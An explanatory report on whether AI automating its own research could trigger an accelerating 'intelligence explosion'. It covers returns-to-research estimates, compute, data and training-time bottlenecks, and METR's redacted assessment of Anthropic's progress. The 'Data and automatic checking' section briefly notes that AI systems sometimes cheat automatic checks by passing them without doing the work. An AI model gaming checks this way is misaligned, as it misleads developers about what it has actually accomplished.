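In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to research on AI software and argued that these returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Tom Houlden followed with a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

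Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% intervals are wide. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could plausibly be below 1 in either field, in which case the process would fade.

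Chan and colleagues used the central values to calculate how progress would speed up if AI automated all research. Averaging the exponents across the three fields gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A would take 24% less time than the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency. After 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This holds only if r stays constant and no shortage of compute, data or anything else slows progress.

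The figure of 17 months is much less certain than the claim that r is above 1, because it depends on the difference between λ and β, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the data can't determine the two exponents separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make discovery 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching the tenfold pace would take 32 months. The figure also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months. Starting from that doubling time would lengthen the 17 months to about 29.

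In the same equations, progress becomes infinitely fast after 19 months, two months after the tenfold speedup. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down there, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. These constraints would presumably begin to slow progress well before that point, perhaps even before the tenfold speedup.

One simplification works in the other direction. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so they leave out any jump in the pace of research when millions of automated researchers begin work. Davidson and Houlden separate r from both this initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software, which determines how long an acceleration could last.

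### What the historical estimates rest on

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from past growth. If algorithmic efficiency has grown by a constant percentage each year, rising research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements. In Jones's equation, that means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1.

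This needs a measure of effort, and none of the available ones is good. Ho and Whitfill's central values come from counting published papers in each field. Counting only papers on language models leaves out useful work from other fields, such as residual connections, a design that nearly all language models use and that owes much to computer vision research. Counting every computer vision paper as well would include a lot of research that never helped language models.

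Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget. They estimated that effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which puts r for language models at about 0.96, compared with 1.9 under the first measure. But OpenAI also builds on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r.

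The measure of progress is no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that the rate of progress was constant. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains for language models that range from threefold to tenfold, depending partly on whether they cover only pretraining or the whole process. With effort tripling each year, a threefold gain gives an r of 1 and a tenfold gain gives an r of 2.1.

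A more serious problem is that training runs grew enormously over the same years. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, so laboratories may have been able to find or use them only because they had more compute. If so, estimates of r attribute progress to researchers that they would not have made with a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias the estimates upward. They also note that most estimates omit improvements made after pretraining, which would bias them downward.

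The formula in which effort grows in step with A leaves out the chips that experiments also need. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI labour multiplied while experimental compute stayed fixed and kept its two-thirds weight, the effective r would fall to a third of its estimated value. Even an r of 1.9 would become 0.63, and all their central estimates would drop below 1. How far extra labour can make up for missing compute is disputed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of the same model.

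Finally, this use of the model goes far beyond any situation in which economists have tested it. Jones designed it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. A company that went from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of 20 million would increase its research labour ten-thousandfold. Discovery would become about 250 times as fast with λ at 0.6, and about 400,000 times as fast with λ at 1.40. At the higher value, a year's discoveries would take little more than a minute, which is too short for any laboratory even to start its experiments.

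The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible for language models, but it can't rule out a value well below 1, especially if compute is fixed. Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the same historical data would add little. They propose experiments instead, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers.

### Has the loop already closed?

Full automation hasn't happened, so the more immediate question is whether r × m is already above 1. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and split m into how much the ECI rises when algorithms improve and how much research effort rises with each ECI point.

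They set r to 1. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they assumed that research effort had also tripled each year because laboratories' staff and chips had both grown at about that rate.

To estimate how much better algorithms raise the ECI, they used Epoch AI's data on existing models, in which the score rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. This is an elasticity of 6.5 in the formula, which uses natural logarithms.

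They had almost no evidence on how much an ECI point adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would have to add:

1 × 6.5 × (gain in effort per point) > 1

For faster research to become self-sustaining, each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from doubling algorithmic efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep progress steady when r is 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if moving from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

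To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. The researchers assumed that AI gave no uplift at the start of this period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026. Uplift that quadruples over 16 points grows by about 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. This is well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold uplift.

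The 9% rests on uncertain numbers, and most of the likely errors make it too high. Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated their uplift. If the true uplift was 2.5 times, as Thomas Kwa estimates, the gain per point falls to 6%. The fourfold figure also covers only people's work, while research also takes compute, which AI does not multiply. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory's speed rises with labour to the power 0.55, so a fourfold uplift makes research only 2.1 times as fast, or 5% per point. The starting value matters less. If AI was slowing developers down in early 2025, as METR's trial suggested, the 9% rises only to 10%.

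The two figures also involve different models. The fourfold uplift came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8's score. The division makes sense only if the two models have similar scores.

The threshold is less secure than the 9%. It is inversely proportional to r and to the elasticity of 6.5, so doubling either of them would halve the gain needed:

| Changed assumption | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed |
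|---|---|---|
| None (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% | 15% |
| Uplift was 2.5 instead of 4 | 6% | 15% |
| Fourfold uplift applies only to labour | 5% | 15% |
| All the uplift came in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| r is 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill, language models) | 9% | 8% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |
| Better algorithms raise the ECI half as much as compute does | 9% | 31% |

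Three of these changes would reverse the conclusion. The tenfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency is the easiest to doubt, because it fits badly with the other numbers. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then with an elasticity of 6.5 the best ECI score should rise by about 17 points a year, not far above the 14 that Epoch AI has measured. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the score should rise by about 25 points a year. This check is rough because public figures for training compute since 2024 are poor.

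A higher r is harder to rule out, but research effort may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this increase out because they didn't know how much of a laboratory's spending goes to running coding models, and because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from before the increase.

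The average also doesn't show when the uplift arrived. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that much of the rise in its code output came in the first half of 2026. If the whole fourfold uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. Applying Greenblatt's formula to that uplift reduces the gain to 10% per point, which would be enough only if r were above about 1.5.

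The loop was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration over the period as a whole, but the calculation supports this much less strongly for the newest models. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their judgement is not separate evidence. A better test would randomly assign researchers to successive models and measure how much more they achieved with each newer model, but existing uplift studies don't report results that can be matched to ECI points.

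## Limits from compute, data, judgement and training time

The calculation of whether AI's feedback loop sustains itself combines people, AI and chips into a single quantity called research effort. But a laboratory could multiply its automated researchers much faster than it could build data centres, collect new data or finish a training run. If any of these limits research, extra AI labour achieves little and the feedback weakens.

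### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

If AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour but no more computing power for experiments, how much more research it gets done depends on how well labour can replace compute. The laboratory can design experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first and drop the weak ones early. But it still has to test the ideas that survive, and some tests need a lot of chips.

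Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions.

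Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula for inputs with a constant σ:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Greenblatt's rule has this form, with powers of 0.45 and 0.55. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

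| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, even an infinite workforce could only double the laboratory's research effort.

Whitfill and Wu also work out what σ means for the feedback loop once AI can do all the research. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and progress accelerates if the returns to research effort (r) exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if improvements get easier to find as they accumulate. They consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion without help from AI.

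### Two answers from the same four laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee, which looks like strong substitution of compute for researchers. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

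Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A laboratory that trains larger models may need larger experiments too, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. They therefore divided research compute by training compute, which gives the number of full-size experiments a laboratory could run. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Pay nevertheless fell as a share of spending, as it would if researchers could not replace experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that research uses researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

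The two versions differ on whether experiments must grow along with the models, and the data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of full-size experiments is the same for every laboratory and year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

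The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make compute and labour mild complements. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The second estimate was close to zero or below it in every such check. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the first estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This slightly favours the version in which compute is a bottleneck.

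Better accounts of laboratory spending would help. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Cunningham and colleagues report that Epoch AI has since estimated similar proportions for Chinese companies. These figures look very different from Whitfill and Wu's ratio, probably in large part because Epoch AI counted only the run that produced each released version, not the trial runs before it. An error in Whitfill and Wu's ratio would have affected their estimates of σ only if the ratio was wrong by a factor that changed over time.

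A laboratory might spend this much on experiments because nothing can replace them, or because compute is cheap compared with researchers. The spending share is consistent with both explanations, but it does show how much compute better research choices could free. If OpenAI had learned the same things in 2024 with half of that other compute, it would have saved about four and a half times what it spent on final runs.

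Researchers could also get around the limit by extrapolating from small experiments. If they could predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But a fixed advantage doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's condition, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. A laboratory that uses the saved compute to train a larger model then needs larger experiments.

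In practice, the supply of compute can grow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Even if research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, a laboratory with plenty of AI labour could triple its research effort by tripling its compute. Progress could then accelerate, but the acceleration would depend on buying chips and so would not be self-sustaining.

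### Algorithms that need large models

Training compute could limit progress even if experiments were free, because many algorithmic improvements work best in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to frontier levels of compute. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. That leaves a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, from changes that would have helped models of any size equally.

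For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about eightfold and nearly a hundredfold.

If training compute stopped growing, laboratories might find better algorithms that they could not yet use. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency adds nothing once it exceeds the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, has no effect until the laboratory gets more compute. With 1,000 units, capability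 rises to 1,000,000.

The pattern may partly reflect what laboratories were looking for. They expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to develop algorithms for small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers working with fixed compute might look for such algorithms. Academic laboratories, which have few chips, already do so to some extent. This could keep the feedback going, but past progress came from a different kind of search, so its rate would be a poor guide to how fast the feedback would run. This could soon matter, because Epoch AI judges that scaling can continue only if companies build computing capacity faster than they do now.

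### Data and automatic checking

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Developers learned to filter the web text used in pretraining and spent heavily on specially made examples and tasks for later training. If Millidge is right, AI that improves only the training code can't sustain the past pace of progress.

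Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering was probably a one-time gain, since a developer can't remove the same bad text twice. But companies can produce more data for later training, and AI can help. The company employee mentioned earlier had already used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress has acted like a larger supply of data. If so, better algorithms would relieve a data shortage.

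The supply of human data looks limited. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for models that outperform them at the task.

Automatic checking avoids both problems in some fields. A model makes many attempts at a mathematical problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempts more likely. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem. The method also suits much of AI research, where an agent can change training code, run it and measure whether it got faster. It suits biology less well, because experiments on cells or patients are slow and expensive, and their results are noisy.

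Good automatic checks are also hard to write. AI systems sometimes cheat, and a model that passes a check without doing the work will learn to cheat more. Developers therefore have to keep improving their checks as models improve. Even so, a shortage of data seems less likely to stop AI from improving training code than from getting better at medicine or management.

### Choosing what to research

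In Jones's model, enough weaker researchers can always replace a better one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is false, then adding more copies of an AI model with poor judgement may also fail to match a better researcher.

The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution when AI attempted research on its own. Chan and colleagues report that models can sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will work. In Anthropic's tests of next steps in research sessions, newer models also did better than older ones, although people still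 chose the problem in the most impressive experiments. This evidence doesn't suggest that people must always choose research directions, but they may continue to do so for long enough to slow the feedback.

Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, from AI's output per unit of compute on those tasks, which he calls efficiency. Research tasks are complements, so even a huge surplus of code can't make up for a shortage of good questions.

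The table shows how many times more research a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers does than its people would do alone. It uses Tadepalli's formula and his main assumption about how well tasks can replace each other, a σ of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 9,000 researchers | AI labour worth 90,000 researchers | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
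| 90% | 10 | 64 | 366 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises research by less than a third. The people working on the other half limit the pace of research, so further efficiency gains add almost nothing. Amdahl's law describes the extreme case, σ = 0, in which even unlimited AI labour would only double the laboratory's research.

Automating a larger share of tasks is not enough either. With AI labour worth 9,000 researchers, raising that share from 50% to 90% increases research from 4.2 to 10 times the human level. Automating more tasks beyond that would add nothing, because the laboratory has only 10,000 researchers' worth of labour in total and would be spreading the same chips over more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

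Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research staff. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. In his main estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After he removes the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra training compute, the capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

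Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not a probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. His central rate of efficiency growth gives only one-sixth weight to the 9% a year that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. If 9% were the right rate for a laboratory with fixed compute, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 and progress would fade quickly.

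The capability return is also less certain than it appears. The estimate of how task lengths are distributed relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. More seriously, a task's length is a poor measure of how much judgement it needs. A senior researcher may take ten minutes to decide which of two projects to drop, and AI may still do this badly even once it can complete week-long programming tasks. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, so they mostly leave out such decisions.

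The model also leaves out experimental compute, the limit that Whitfill and Wu studied, and this omission makes an explosion look easier. It counts better-than-human judgement as just another efficiency gain, but an AI that chose research directions much better than any person might speed up research by more than the model allows.

### Months of training

Even perfect researchers would have to wait for their models to train. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit developers would reach around 2027 on current trends.

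A long training run delays feedback, but researchers can keep finding improvements while it runs. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, where progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, algorithmic efficiency would by then double roughly every two weeks. A model that took three months to train would be six or seven doublings out of date when it was finished. The next model could still be a huge improvement, but the AI systems designing it would be much less capable than the scenario assumes, so progress would accelerate more slowly.

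Laboratories can shorten the wait by improving an existing model through further training after pretraining, or by giving it better tools. They can also run the same model with less compute, which lets them run more AI researchers without training a new model. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given capability, a 90-day run can take 45 days on the same chips, provided the laboratory accepts the same capability instead of training a better model.

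GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against a larger run because it would have taken too long in a competitive market, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far any of these methods can go.

### Growth spurts and narrow gains

These limits could produce growth spurts rather than one long acceleration, with each spurt ending when the parts of model training that AI doesn't improve hold back the rest. AI will probably speed up work most where results take little compute to check, such as in writing the code that runs trained models. A new model architecture is much harder to judge, because its advantages may appear only after an expensive training run.

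An experiment by METR shows how a spurt might fade. It compared how much people and AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, for the same money. METR estimated from interviews that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on people kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results came from a single run, so the exact point at which they stalled is unreliable.

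Cunningham and colleagues connect this result to an "apple-picking" model of research, in which AI quickly picks all the fruit it can reach and then gains little from further searching. A better AI system can reach higher, so each release could start a new spurt of progress. Whether these spurts add up to a lasting acceleration depends on how many new improvements each system can find and how many of them help to build the next system.

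Progress could also accelerate in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so a laboratory's models could get better at writing training code at an accelerating rate while getting better at managing construction projects no faster than before.

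Many tasks outside AI research are also easy to check, so the boundary would not be that sharp. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to reach software development and much of mathematics, and perhaps to produce new materials through computational chemistry. Work with vague goals and slow feedback would lag behind. The lag could end suddenly if narrow research produced a general method, such as a way for models already in use to learn a new job from a few examples. A hospital could then train a system on its own cases without waiting for an AI laboratory to collect the data.

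## Has AI progress already accelerated?

To show that AI has already sped up its own development, researchers need evidence that capabilities are improving faster than before and that AI is the cause, rather than faster chip purchases, more staff, better data or one important discovery.

A single discovery can look like acceleration for a while. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on some index, and a new training method then adds 5 points at once. Models gain 15 points that year, so progress seems 1.5 times as fast, but the next year they gain 10 again. It takes scores from several models released after the jump to tell whether the underlying rate of progress has changed.

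### The public record

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up on four measures of AI capability. The researchers fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which climbs ever more steeply, and checked how well each curve predicted results they had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

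OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024. At that time, AI wrote at most a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged. If the share was similar at OpenAI, AI-assisted research is unlikely to have caused the acceleration that reasoning models brought.

The ECI gives no clear sign of a further change. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, though a two-year average would hide a change near the end of the period.

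METR's time horizons have also grown faster. The table uses METR's estimates as *Understanding AI* reports them, and the last column gives the implied doubling times.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
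| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Doubling times based on two models are unstable. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, so that pair would give a doubling time of two months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year recently, which shortens the doubling time from roughly seven months to three and a half.

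The post also gives a reason to expect the faster growth to end. The growth may have come from rapidly increasing the compute for reinforcement learning, which probably could not continue for much more than a year after the post was written. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects instead that models have improved mainly by using more compute on each task. Ryan Greenblatt disputes this, but if Ord is right, growth should also slow soon. Neither explanation requires AI to do any research. Even if growth slows, models would keep their gains. After two years of the faster doubling, time horizons would be about ten times as long as under the old trend.

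METR distrusts its newest time-horizon estimates. It can estimate a model's horizon reliably only if the model fails enough of the test's tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added the warning along with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR pays people to attempt the tasks without the background knowledge an employee would have, so it probably overestimates how long an expert would need. If that makes every horizon too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Missing estimates are a bigger problem. In early September 2026 METR had still published none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the series can't show whether progress sped up in the months when AI's share of laboratory work was rising fastest.

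Anthropic's scores jumped in the spring of 2026, and people disagreed about why. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four explanations. First, the jump could be noise, or Anthropic could have caught up after lagging on the ECI. Second, Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger, and Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months. Third, the models could have learned general skills for working as agents, in which case their scores on agent benchmarks should keep accelerating. Fourth, AI could have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. Todd doubted the fourth explanation, and Anthropic credited the gains to human work, though it gave no details.

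### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

One model was not enough to settle the question, but METR later gained access to several newer ones. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic models, mostly for analysing data.

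In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's summary of the evidence it saw, which included benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

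METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR reached these estimates by judgement, based on all the evidence, and reports that the staff who worked on the project still disagreed.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

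The result depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. That value may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

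METR lists other ways it could be wrong. The AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may rise faster than broader ability. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast. In the other direction, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes underestimated growth in models' real-world effects.

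The assessment also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

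Including the internal models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, but they are important for telling a steeper slope from a single jump. Zvi accepts that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument much harder, because their scores keep rising quickly after the jump. However, outsiders can't test these models, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already score near the maximum.

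### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. Bot Mutiny calls that figure a guess, and METR says it is substantially uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster growth began.

The case for crediting AI with any acceleration rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR regards a large acceleration as surprising in principle, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. A much faster pace would therefore probably need a remarkable increase in some other input, and METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. AI labour is the obvious candidate, since the amount of research work that Anthropic gives to AI has grown enormously. But this argument could have missed another cause, and an unusually good run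 of human ideas would be hard to rule out.

Staff reports also suggest that AI progress has accelerated. According to The Indian Express, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

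A twelvefold uplift is also more than is needed to explain the measured acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.7 would be enough to produce this if all progress came from research. If half of the progress came from larger training runs, the uplift would have to be about 5. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March lies between those figures. This calculation leaves out the help researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025, and it assumes that improvements have not become harder to find since then.

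Most of the gain seems to come from AI assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic described early results, or "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

METR also looked for limits that could stop an acceleration, and saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. This is useful evidence on a question that Whitfill and Wu could not answer from public data, but METR doesn't consider it conclusive, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The finding also leaves open whether shortages will slow progress, which can happen long before they prevent it.

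### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who had seen it might have reached a different conclusion. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

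METR disclosed some reasons to examine that judgement carefully. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

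Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it would help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one to hide a total, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, because a competitor would learn little from the total about how to match it.

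### Anthropic's threshold

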